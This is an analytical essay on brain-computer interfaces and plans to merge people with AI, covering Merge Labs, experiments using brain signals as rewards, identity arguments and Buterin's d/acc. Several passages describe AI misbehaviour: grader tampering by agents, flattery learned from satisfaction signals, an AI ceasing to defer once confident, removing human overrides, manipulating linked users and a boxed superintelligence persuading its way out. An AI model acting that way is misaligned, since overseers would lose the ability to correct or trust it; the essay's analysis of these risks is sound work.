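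Neurons would probably need new genes to make such proteins. Merge won't say how it would deliver those genes, but Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, in which a carrier such as a modified virus takes genetic instructions into cells. No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and a dose large enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

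Gene therapy would also make the device harder to remove. People can take off a headset, and surgeons have removed implants, but nobody has a good way to remove a gene from billions of neurons. Switching off the ultrasound would stop the reading but leave the proteins in place. Bioengineers might find a way to shut the gene down, perhaps with a drug, and a healthy person would have good reason to ask about that before accepting treatment.

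### Writing with sound

Ultrasound can also change what neurons do by slightly varying the pressure on them. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) reports that researchers can focus the sound to within a few millimetres in good conditions, and can excite or inhibit neurons by adjusting its intensity, duration and frequency. The sound reaches deep parts of the brain without electrodes, though a region 3 millimetres across contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Exciting or inhibiting them all together might change a person's mood or ease pain, but conveying a sentence, let alone an AI's reasoning, would take far finer control.

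Some researchers hope to get that control through sonogenetics, which uses added genes to make chosen neurons sensitive to sound. Zhang says systems that both read and write with ultrasound are still at the proof-of-concept stage. The effects of long-term exposure are also unclear. Shapiro points out that doctors use ultrasound to image babies, but those scans last minutes, and a merge device might run all day for decades.

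Even coarse writing to the brain can change what a person wants. Avvenire describes an experiment in which people with severe opioid addiction received 20 minutes of ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, on both sides of the brain. Their desire for drugs fell, and the effect lasted up to 90 days. If the result holds up, it would be wonderful news for patients who want to stop craving a drug. It also creates a problem for anyone who expects human wants to steer the merged system, because the same technology could change those wants.

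### Other routes around the scalpel

Merge competes with Bridge Neurotech, run by Will Biederman, who founded Forest with Norman and Aflalo. Bridge emerged in October 2026 with $13.5 million to build a wearable ultrasound device, and it will license its ultrasound chips from Butterfly Network, according to Constantin's *'The pieces are finally in place'* (2026). Before its founders split, Forest's team had detected brain signals linked to hearing in patients with head injuries, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Infobae adds that Merge still hadn't said which medical or commercial uses it intends.

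The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has for decades predicted that humans and machines will merge, joined a different start-up, Subsense, in September 2026 as an adviser on products and vision (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense wants users to inhale charged nanoparticles that would travel from the nose into the brain. Magnetic coils in a headset would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. At the event where it introduced Kurzweil, the company displayed a headset that didn't work, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

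Conduit is collecting large amounts of data from sensors outside the head to train models that turn thoughts into text. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines using this technology at work in 2027. When she looks at some plots and feels confused by the labels, her AI agent fixes them. Then, while making coffee, she briefly thinks about what to say to a job candidate at lunch the next day, and the agent updates a plot for the occasion. She calls this scenario optimistic but highly plausible.

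Her scenario is appealing, but nobody asked for the second plot. The software sends her decoded thoughts automatically every ten seconds, which removes the confirmation step that Jiang thought would keep people in control of what they send. That does little harm when the result is a plot, but it would be riskier if the agent could also send messages or spend money.

### When the AI company interprets the signal

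OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promises that the company will collaborate with Merge on scientific AI models as well as fund it. It also says the interfaces will benefit from "AI operating systems" that interpret a user's intent from limited and noisy signals.

Noise gives the interpreter a lot of influence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. To judge which of two things a user wants, a decoder multiplies the odds it would have given beforehand by the odds the brain signal supports. Suppose someone usually orders coffee, so the software starts at 9 to 1 for coffee. Today they want tea, and a noisy signal favours tea by 3 to 1. The result is

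9/1 × 1/3 = 3/1

and the software orders coffee. With a clearer signal that favoured tea by 30 to 1, the odds would be 9 to 30 and the person would get tea. The weaker the signal, the more the outcome depends on the software's starting assumptions, and whoever trains the software chooses those.

This makes the conflict of interest more serious than it usually is when a chief executive's company invests in another of his companies. OpenAI earns more when people use its AI more. If it also helped build the software that infers what users want, it would have a financial reason to have that software infer that they want its AI. Users would struggle to notice a slight bias in the starting odds, especially since the system would often guess right. Nobody has shown that OpenAI plans to do this. Merge could reduce the temptation by letting users connect any company's AI and by showing them each inferred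 request before the AI acts on it.

There is also an ordinary conflict of interest, because Altman has roles at both OpenAI and Merge, where he sits on the board. OpenAI's announcement says that he co-founded Merge "in a personal capacity" but doesn't explain how OpenAI handled his two roles or specify who would have access to recordings from Merge's devices. Coherence Neuro, a brain-implant company that OpenAI's investment fund backed in October 2026, has been clearer about data access. Its chief executive said that nothing in the contracts gives OpenAI any brain or health data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI quiere probar implantes cerebrales que puedan detectar y tratar el cáncer* (2026).

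### Who gets in, and who owns it

Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on, and who would get to merge. They expect the rich to keep the merge for themselves, since Silicon Valley's billionaires already live in gated communities and build bunkers. Torres thinks everyone else would be left behind and eventually eliminated.

Merge says it aims to make its technology "accessible for anyone to use", and Shapiro says the founders want it to be safe and non-invasive enough for as many people as possible. Having raised $252 million, the company also has a commercial reason to want a large market. By Torres's own figures, ChatGPT has 900 million users a week, so OpenAI has not kept its present product for an elite. Torres goes further than the evidence in claiming that the masses will never be admitted. They also describe enslavement and elimination as Altman's best case,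 but his best case was a team whose members look after one another.

The cost of gene therapy is a better reason to worry about access. Prices might fall a long way, as they did for mobile phones, but early buyers could have years of advantage first. If the merge gave them much greater abilities, they might use that time to set the rules for everyone who came later, which would leave most people outside Altman's team.

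Torres's question about ownership would remain even if everyone had access. Nearly anyone can open a social media account, but users don't decide what the feed optimizes for. Someone whose memory or reasoning ran partly on a company's servers would depend on that company's prices, policies and survival. Wide access could also make it harder to refuse. Torres quotes Kurzweil's warning that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If employers came to expect the abilities a merge provides, people could keep a legal right to refuse, but few could afford to use it.

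### Would the person survive?

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different problem in her book *Artificial You* (2019). She imagines a shopper who buys one brain enhancement after another, believing each is an improvement. Schneider thinks the shopper might be gradually ending their own life.

She has two main reasons. The first is that nobody knows whether computer chips can support consciousness. If they can't, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for experience would end it, even if the person kept talking and behaving as before. The second is that the result might be conscious but be someone else. Many people who hope to be uploaded believe that a person is a pattern of information, which could move from brain to computer. But a computer could run two copies of the same pattern. The copies would be two different people, so they couldn't both be the original. Having the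 same pattern as you therefore isn't enough to make someone you.

David Chalmers, another philosopher, is more hopeful about gradual change. In *The Singularity* (2010) he imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. Dave is called Dave₀ at the start and Dave₁₀₀ when none of his biological brain remains. It seems implausible that replacing 1 per cent of a brain with a working equivalent would kill anyone, so Dave₁ is Dave₀, Dave₂ is Dave₁, and so on. If A is B and B is C, then A is C, so Dave₁₀₀ is Dave₀. Chalmers is reasonably confident that someone who uploaded in this way would survive.

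A sceptic can answer that similar reasoning would prove a heap of sand remains a heap after someone removes every grain, since no single grain seems to make the difference. But Chalmers doesn't rely only on the steps being small. Each circuit also does exactly what the neurons did, so he thinks Dave's consciousness would probably continue without a break. Schneider doubts that anyone can assume this of a chip.

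Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers replacement and doesn't automatically extend to enhancement. Dave₁₀₀ thinks just as Dave₀ did, whereas Altman wants to "level up" humans, which means changing how they think. People survive large mental changes, such as growing up, so they could survive enhancement too. But if an AI came to do nearly all of a person's reasoning and planning, it would be unclear how much of the person was left.

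Both arguments matter for uploading and for deeper forms of merge, but not for what Merge is building now, since its proteins would sit inside neurons that keep working. If Schneider's fears are justified, a deeper merge would gradually replace people, which is one of the outcomes Altman hoped merging would prevent. If Chalmers is right, Dave would still be the same person at the end, but he would be running on hardware that somebody else might own and could switch off.

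## Brain recordings as an aid to alignment

Musk wants people to feel that the AI is part of them. The more modest plan is to train a separate AI on brain recordings. It doesn't need the steering premise, but it assumes that the recordings contain something about human values that words and ratings leave out, and that the AI will act on what it learns.

### What a recording could add

Developers already train AI on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which output people will prefer. They then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Several other alignment methods also need a person, and recordings might help with each:

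- In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of an AI, and developers train the AI to imitate the assisted person. With recordings, the AI could imitate some of the person's brain activity along with their words. It might then reach its answers in a more human way, instead of finding an alien route to the same sentences.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. A recording might reveal which argument made the judge hesitate.
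- In value learning, an AI works out what people want from what they do. Someone who refuses a second slice of cake may be full, on a diet or just polite, and a recording might rule out one of these explanations.

Half an hour with a brain sensor would produce far more data than half an hour at a keyboard, but much of it would be noise, and the recordings would have no labels. To learn what a person's amusement or disgust looks like in the data, researchers would have to show them funny or disgusting things and ask how they felt. The researchers might then learn nearly as much from a rating of 1 to 10 as from the recording. Heart rate and facial expressions are also cheaper to measure.

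Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, adopts a sensible test: brain data are worth collecting if they cost less than behavioural data, or if behaviour can't reveal the same information. He proposes to add a brain signal to RLHF, so that training favours outputs *y* to a prompt *x* with a high value of

*r*(*x*, *y*) + α*B*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*))

Here *r* is the reward model's score, based on stated preferences, and *B* is a number derived from activity in brain regions that respond to value. The last term discourages the model from drifting far from an earlier version of itself, by comparing the probabilities the two versions give to the output. The developers choose α, the weight of the brain signal, and β, the weight of the last term.

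Suppose a polished answer scores 0.8 on stated preferences and a plain one 0.7, but the brain signal is −0.4 for the polished answer and +0.1 for the plain one. With α at 0.5 and the last term left out, the polished answer gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the plain one gets 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.75, so the brain signal reverses their order. That would be an improvement if the person had half noticed a mistake in the polished answer. But if the polished answer contained an unwelcome truth, the training would teach the model to avoid such truths. Donoso's paper is theoretical, and he acknowledges that it is hard to infer a mental process from activity in a brain region.

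### A car that learned from drivers' surprise

The clearest experiment so far used simulated driving. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded drivers with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. They looked for the P3, a rise in voltage 300 to 500 milliseconds after something surprising. The method has three stages:

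1. Drivers in virtual reality followed a car that braked without warning every few seconds. Zhuang and colleagues recruited 32 people and kept the data of 20. The others got motion sick or didn't engage with the task.
2. They trained a small neural network to predict from images of the road whether a driver would show a strong P3. It was right 82 per cent of the time, so nobody needed to wear electrodes after this stage.
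3. They trained a driving program by trial and error in a simulator. At each moment its reward was the ordinary driving reward minus *p*, the predicted probability of a strong P3.

The ordinary reward deducted 100 points for a collision, penalised standing still and favoured a good following distance. Subtracting *p* gave the program an earlier warning, because a scene that would alarm a driver lowered the reward even if no crash followed.

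The program averaged 79 out of 100 on a driving score when following another car. The same learning method scored 16 without the brain-based term, and 66 with an RLHF reward model built from three people's judgements of 2,000 pairs of video clips. In a left-turn test, the program scored 57, compared with 45 without the brain-based term and 49 with the RLHF model. The gains over RLHF are uncertain, because each average comes from five training runs and the car-following scores had spreads of 31 and 39 points. Zhuang and colleagues tested brain signals and stated preferences separately, so the experiment can't show whether the two work better together, as Donoso hopes.

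The P3 indicates surprise and effort, and the researchers decided that the car should avoid causing them. That makes sense for driving, but a novelist's writing assistant trained to avoid surprise would be useless. The EEG does not show whether surprise is desirable.

### Robots, pictures and moral judgements

Other experiments use the error-related potential, a brain response that appears when someone sees a mistake. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) turned it into a reward of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the decoded probability that the person saw an error. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting other objects. In the last third of training, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time. Arms trained only with rewards for success and penalties for collisions never succeeded in that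 phase, while arms trained with a detailed, hand-written reward succeeded 54 per cent of the time.

However, Kim and colleagues replayed recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot, not this arm, so their software had to choose a recording for each movement. The result supports the narrower claim that a program can learn from a noisy error signal. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) likewise reports faster learning on a robot arm with seven joints.

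Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, used EEG to guide image generators. Ten people judged 130 images each, and the best decoder correctly classified whether they were satisfied about 81 per cent of the time. When it detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the generator produced a new image. For GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that users found satisfactory rose from 65 to 92 per cent.

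The comparison was with the first image, though, and any system should improve when given several attempts. To show that EEG helped, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to compare it with random retries or with a button. A yes-or-no signal that is right 81 per cent of the time carries only about 0.3 bits if errors are equally likely for both answers, while a reliable button press carries one bit. Zhang and colleagues also discarded trials in which people changed their minds, where a brain signal might add most to a rating. Even 0.3 bits could be valuable to someone who can't press a button, although all ten participants were healthy.

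None of these experiments changed an AI's moral values. Karpov, Cho and colleagues came closer in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024). They trained small language models on brain scans of people judging whether actions were wrong, but the scans didn't improve the models' accuracy on a test of everyday morality. The training also didn't make the models' internal activity more similar to the brain activity; in one model, the correlation went from 0.271 to 0.273. Karpov and colleagues think larger datasets might help.

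Brain data have done more for language skills. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), models tuned to resemble brain activity more closely did better on linguistic tasks than models that kept their existing resemblance. Collecting such data may also get cheaper. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that training on several people's scans together cut the data needed for each new person fivefold. Here "brain alignment" means similarity to brain activity, which differs from alignment in the safety sense because people with human brains can still be cruel.

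The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes tuning AI on brain data, among other approaches, but argues that some of the most useful work cannot be done until researchers have better tools and much more data. One of the roadmap's co-authors adds in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* that not everything about humans is safe, and would copy only the abilities that help.

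### Why more data may not be better data

An AI trained hard to produce a signal of satisfaction will learn to do whatever produces it, which might include flattery. Ratings have this problem too, but a person can stop and think before giving a rating, which isn't possible with an involuntary brain response. Donoso considers it an advantage that these signals are automatic, because that makes them more immediate and objective. But it also means that the AI may learn from reactions the person would reject on reflection.

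More data could also make an AI less willing to let people correct it. In some designs, the AI defers to its user because it is unsure what the user wants. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to the user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average. Asking first is worth 6, if the user always stops a bad action, so asking gains four points. Now suppose brain data make the AI 99 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting is then worth 9.8 points and asking 9.9, so even a small delay can make asking worse than acting at once.

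This is harmless if the AI's confidence is justified. But if, for example, its decoder consistently mistakes excitement for approval, more recordings from the same decoder will make the AI more confident in that mistake, and it will no longer have a reason to ask. Developers would need a design that still lets people stop an AI that believes it knows what they want.

Developers would also choose which signals count and how heavily, so they would have much of the power to set goals. People who supply recordings could take off the headset, and laws on neural data might let them delete their files, but deletion would not automatically remove what a model had already learned from those files. Still, the proposal has one attraction that Butler's lacks, because an AI that really cared about people would have a reason to protect them even when it no longer needed them.

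### A two-hour ranking

In January 2023, 16 researchers and other specialists met to consider how neurotechnology could help with alignment. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, they brainstormed for part of a two-hour session and sorted their ideas into six groups:

- using BCIs to extract human knowledge and values
- using BCIs to create a reward signal for AI
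- studying how people form values, so that AI might form them in a similar way
- enhancing people
- cyborgism, which they defined broadly enough to include implants
- whole brain emulation, meaning a working copy of a brain in software

Participants then split into working groups, each of which ranked all six approaches on one measure, such as feasibility, development time or impact on alignment if the approach succeeded. Nobody chose to rank cost, so the organisers did it quickly themselves. The approaches ranked highest for impact were also ranked least feasible and slowest to develop. The exception was cyborgism, which participants thought would be slow and difficult without a correspondingly large benefit. The organisers recommended exploring several approaches, rather than choosing one, while so much remained uncertain.

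These are quick guesses by a small group. Participants ranked feasibility as if good enough devices already existed, and timing assuming neuroscience would go very well. Even with these generous assumptions, the organisers saw a major risk for all six approaches that the hardware would arrive after human-level AI.

One commenter proposed the much simpler approach of measuring crude signals of fear or disgust from several people. A cheap EEG headset or a watch that measures skin response might be enough. These signals might be more trustworthy than the AI ratings that developers often use in place of human ratings. Researchers could test this now, but Zhuang's, Kim's and Zhang's teams didn't compare their brain signals with AI ratings.

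### niplav's search for a path

The pseudonymous writer niplav couldn't find a satisfactory explanation of how BCIs would make AI go well, so they collected the arguments in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. They noted that they were neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher.

BCIs might make people better thinkers, advance brain science and help people inspect an AI's reasoning as it happens. A person might also become a component of an AI system. The person could score possible outcomes for the AI to pursue, although the brain probably has no separate store of ultimate goals for the AI to consult. They could do the long-term planning while the AI handled short-term steps, but this would slow the system down. They could also have the power to override the AI's actions, but an unaligned AI would have a reason to get rid of the override.

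niplav's main objection is that a BCI only speeds up things people can already do with a keyboard, such as giving feedback or examining a neural network. If it made supervisors twice as effective, an AI that became twice as capable would cancel the gain. People building more powerful AI could buy the same devices. Money spent on BCIs might also do more good in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside.

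After weighing all this, niplav valued BCI research for alignment about 1.5 times as highly as before, but still expected other approaches to do more good. They worried that Musk had founded a company on the idea without anyone having described in enough detail how it would succeed. The later experiments cover one small part of this, turning a recording into a reward, for tasks where the designers already knew what good performance looked like.

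### Connection without shared goals

The central objection to merging with AI, which also applies to Musk's argument from bandwidth, is that a link carries signals between a person and an AI but doesn't give them the same goals.

An unaligned AI would have reason to exploit the connection, because it could use the person to act in the world, for example to start more copies of itself. It would also have reason to manipulate or exclude the person if they could interfere with its plans. niplav points out that people evolved among others who tried to deceive them with words, so they have some defences against persuasion, but the brain probably has none against an adversary that can alter its activity directly. niplav concludes that merging would help only if the AI was already aligned, or if it wasn't a system that pursues a goal as far as it can.

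In a comment quoted by one of niplav's readers, Carl Shulman drew the same conclusion about using BCIs to create aligned AI. He wrote that the plan needs an aligned AI to link with "and so is superfluous". People who had such an AI could ask it for a BCI later if they still wanted one.

The objection applies less to recordings, because an AI that can only read the brain can't rewrite it. It could still learn a lot about how to manipulate people, and then do so through an ordinary screen. A reply in the forum thread *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* argues that recordings would help an AI understand human values, whereas the difficulty in alignment is aiming an AI's thinking at any chosen goal. An AI could understand people's values very well and still act against them, as a con artist does. Developers could also build the recordings into the AI's reward, but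 the AI might then learn to tamper with the reward, as OpenAI's agents did with their grader.

Another of niplav's readers suggested using narrow AI to avoid the problem. Implants would connect people to one another, and the AI would only translate between their differently organised brains. People might become superintelligent together without building a general AI. Neuralink's cursor decoder gives this some support because it converts neural spikes into cursor movement and has no plans that its user could obstruct.

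But software that moves a cursor only has to work out a direction and a speed, while software that translates thoughts between two people might need a detailed understanding of what they both mean. It's unclear whether a system that capable would remain narrow and passive. Whoever updated the software could also change what people received from each other. The reader also assumed that humans are already aligned with human values "on average", but that wouldn't protect someone whose brain was connected to a would-be dictator's. And the group would have to become superintelligent before anyone built a general AI that worked alone.

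## Enhancing people before superintelligence arrives

Anyone who hopes to keep people in charge by making them more capable is in a race with the companies building AI. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a plan he calls d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, and he thinks people should eventually join with AI so that they still have a say in the future. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had considered enhancement as an alternative to AI, but he ended up less sure of it than he had hoped.

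### Vinge's easier road

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't think laws could prevent it, because if one country banned an advance, someone else would just get it first. He also didn't think people could keep such an intelligence locked up. He compared it to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to escape.

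He called the alternative intelligence amplification, meaning using computers, networks and interfaces to raise what people can do. He thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because people already embody solutions to the hardest problems. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, five years before Kasparov played such a match in León. He also proposed direct links to the brain, and thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. Neuralink's best participant has reached about 11 bits per second.

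Vinge reported that he had hoped to show amplification was the safer approach but couldn't, though people sometimes cite him for that view. He was sure only that amplification might give people more options. One of his reviewers had pointed out that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

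Enhancing people hasn't proved easier than building AI so far, at least when it involves working directly on the brain. Vinge was right that networks and portable computers would spread quickly, but these have helped AI as well as people. Developers train language models on text that people put on the internet.

### What d/acc would speed up

Buterin set out his plan in *My techno-optimism* (2023), partly in response to "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He agreed that delay does great harm but thought that the direction of progress matters too. The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. To decide whether to speed up a technology, he asks whether it makes people easier to attack or easier to protect, and whether the protection relies on a powerful central authority. His model is Switzerland,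 which he thinks can leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade.

He would accelerate work in four areas:

- Resilient infrastructure would let people survive without long supply chains. Buterin thinks broken supply chains would cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- Defences against disease include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local laboratories can make from open instructions.
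- Computer security includes hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove one fact without revealing others. Someone could prove that they hold a passport from a certain country without revealing which citizen they are.
- Defences against misinformation include Community Notes, a system on X that favours corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

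He said much less about what to slow down. He worried that enthusiasm for military technology depends on assuming the strongest country will always be one of the good guys, and he opposed superintelligent AI that acts independently of people. But he later admitted that the 2023 essay contained no specific plan for slowing anything down.

### From defence to integration

None of these defences is a plan for living beside a superintelligence. Buterin considered the main options and thought each would probably leave people as pets, or worse.

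A single international body could build superintelligence, but Buterin doubted that people would trust anyone with that much power. In each of nine small online polls, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly. The polls reached people who follow Buterin, so they are weak evidence of public opinion, but he was right that such a body would have enormous power.

Many companies could instead build rival AIs that keep one another in check. He knew from Ethereum that such a balance is hard to maintain. The share of the network running its most popular software fell from over 70 per cent to under 45, but only because people worked to reduce it. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead of its rivals before anyone had time to respond.

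People could also try to stay in command of much more intelligent machines, but the machines might persuade them to give up control. Buterin compared the machines' position to that of an adult legally enslaved to an eight-year-old, who could probably talk the child into signing a paper setting them free, given enough time. Even if the machines never tried this, societies that let them take the lead would outperform those that insisted on human control.

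The remaining option was closer integration, which Buterin would start with ordinary tools, such as image editors in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture. Brain-computer interfaces would then cut the time for each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains through biology and eventually upload their minds. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) kept the same order, from AI as a tool to a superintelligence made of closely joined people and machines.

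Buterin believes the steering premise because people who give feedback at every step have less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI. But his argument about competition also applies here. Suppose someone needs five seconds to read a suggestion and decide, and two more to type a reply. A perfect implant would eliminate only the typing, cutting seven seconds to five. Buterin imagines an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, so in those five seconds it could do 83 minutes' worth of human thinking. A rival who ran the same AI without human feedback would be far ahead.

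The person can keep up only if their thinking speeds up too, which may be why his plan doesn't stop at implants. But then people's agency depends on the plan's last and most speculative stages, unless something prevents others from running AI on its own.

### Competing by implant

The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy thinks nothing will prevent superintelligence. In his undated slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he rejects the usual responses in a line each. He argues that people can't unplug a superintelligence because it would have spread across many computers, and can't contain it better because they are gullible. They can't slow AI down because there are "no actual brakes", and safety measures added after training lead to endless jailbreaks (tricks that get around them). He sees more promise in giving people a "competitive substrate", meaning hardware on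 which human minds could match AI.

McConaghy calls the plan bci/acc. It begins with devices that healthy people might buy for fun, such as glasses that record what the wearer sees and retrieve it on request, or a way to send a text by thinking it. Users would then want better performance than sensors outside the skull can give. Implants would connect them to a silicon "co-brain" with at least 100 times the storage and computing power of the biological one, limited at first by the slow connection between the two. As the connection improved, the silicon would do more of the thinking, until people could leave biology behind. McConaghy reassures his audience that "it's all still you", but in his slides he doesn't answer Bostrom's objection that the ability would then belong to the silicon.

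In *bci/acc*, another set of slides, McConaghy argues that regulators are "bike-shedding" over BCIs. The term comes from a story about a committee that approves a nuclear reactor with little discussion and then argues at length about a bicycle shed. He roughly estimates that regulators give 95 per cent of their attention to whether a device is safe for patients with a particular condition, and 5 per cent to the existential risk for all humanity. He expects that either Western governments will allow implants in healthy people because of that risk, or smaller countries will allow them first.

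Looser rules would help only if they brought enhancement in time and enhancement then prevented a catastrophe. The first looks very unlikely, because nobody yet has an implant that makes a healthy person think better. Looser rules would mostly give people implants for controlling a cursor sooner and with less testing. A few serious injuries could also turn the public against the whole field. The argument for looser rules would be strong if regulation were the main obstacle to enhancement, since a small chance of saving everyone could justify a good deal of extra risk to volunteers.

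### How fast each side is moving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks, many of them in software, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

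METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months over 2019–2025, but at 89 days since 2024. Later readings by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months. If the horizon keeps doubling every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

*H* = 16 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours.

In three years, the horizon would be about 8,200 hours (four years of full-time work) if *d* is four months, or about 565 hours (14 weeks) if *d* is seven months. Either forecast could easily be wrong, since trends end and real work is messier than test tasks. A system that could do months of programming on its own also might not be a superintelligence. Still, progress doesn't seem to have slowed since METR's tasks stopped giving clear readings. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about the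 same pace as before.

Brain implants have moved much more slowly. Surgeons in Grenoble began using deep brain stimulation for tremor in 1987, and US regulators approved a device for it in 1997. A surgeon in Los Angeles gave patients the first American cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, in 1961, and regulators approved one in 1984. Decades later, both are still medical treatments, and healthy people don't get them as enhancements.

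Neuralink put its first implant in a patient in January 2024, so these two histories would suggest approval between 2034 and 2047. Approval could well come sooner, since engineers know far more now and Neuralink's pivotal trial already has permission to start. But it would cover only patients. To sell an enhancement to healthy people, a company would need one that works, and then years more evidence that it is worth the surgery.

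Genetic enhancement would take even longer, because a child born from an edited embryo next year wouldn't start a research career until the late 2040s. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Biological superintelligence*, one commenter thought most people expect human-level AI to arrive before uploading or good BCIs, but had no citations ready.

I think the case against enhancement is right if superintelligence is less than about ten years away. But Buterin's own range in 2025 was five to fifty years, and fifty years would allow time for several generations of implants. The case therefore depends on forecasts that nobody can make with much confidence.

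### Could AI speed up the implants?

AI already helps decode brain signals, for example by making Neuralink's calibration quicker. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay, predicts that neural interfaces will become one of AI's most transformative uses within a decade. Even in this optimistic forecast, the main examples are medical, involving people who can't speak or move and patients whose disorders resist drugs.

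Amdahl's law again limits how much AI can speed up the process. Suppose it takes 15 years to get from a first patient to healthy users, and seven of those go into design, engineering and decoding. If AI did all of that instantly, eight years of operations, healing and follow-up would remain. AI could shorten these too if it predicted side effects well enough for regulators to accept a simulation in place of years of observation. But an AI that understood the brain that thoroughly might already be close to the superintelligence the implants were meant to prepare people for.

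Devices outside the body avoid most of this delay. Buterin mentions eye tracking and wristbands that read the electrical activity of muscles, and healthy people could have good versions of both within a few years. These devices would let people instruct an AI faster, but wouldn't make them better at judging its answers, which is where people in the human–AI experiments fell short.

### Could people slow the AI?

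Critics in the AI safety community told Buterin that his 2023 plan would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that general AI might be only three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. He replied in a 2025 essay with two ways to restrain AI.

He would first make people legally liable for harm their AI causes, starting with users. He thinks this would favour AI that extends its user's thinking over AI that acts on its own, because the first kind is less likely to do something disastrous that its user never wanted. He would also consider making the owners of hacked machines liable, to give everyone a reason to secure their computers. He concedes that armies are above such laws, and he thinks they are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

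If liability weren't enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause". Windows Central quotes him as saying the aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical time. Large AI chips would run only if they received new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its army. Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps, because a program that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

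A pause of that length wouldn't be enough for enhancement to come first. If superintelligence were five years away and useful enhancement for healthy people were 15 years away, a two-year pause would close a fifth of the gap. Working harder during the pause wouldn't let researchers find out in one year what an implant does to a brain over ten. Buterin thinks a year of wartime effort can be worth a hundred years of complacent work, which may be true of installing air filters or fixing insecure software, but not of studying an implant's long-term effects.

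A longer slowdown would need political support, and in 2026 the leading AI companies began to ask for something like it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could discover that a model is dangerous, but that would delay AI progress only if a company then stopped its work. OpenAI did stop some of its training for two weeks that summer, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but enhancement would need a delay hundreds of times longer.

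The US government doesn't want a slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He and six technology companies signed an accord that month, but it is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

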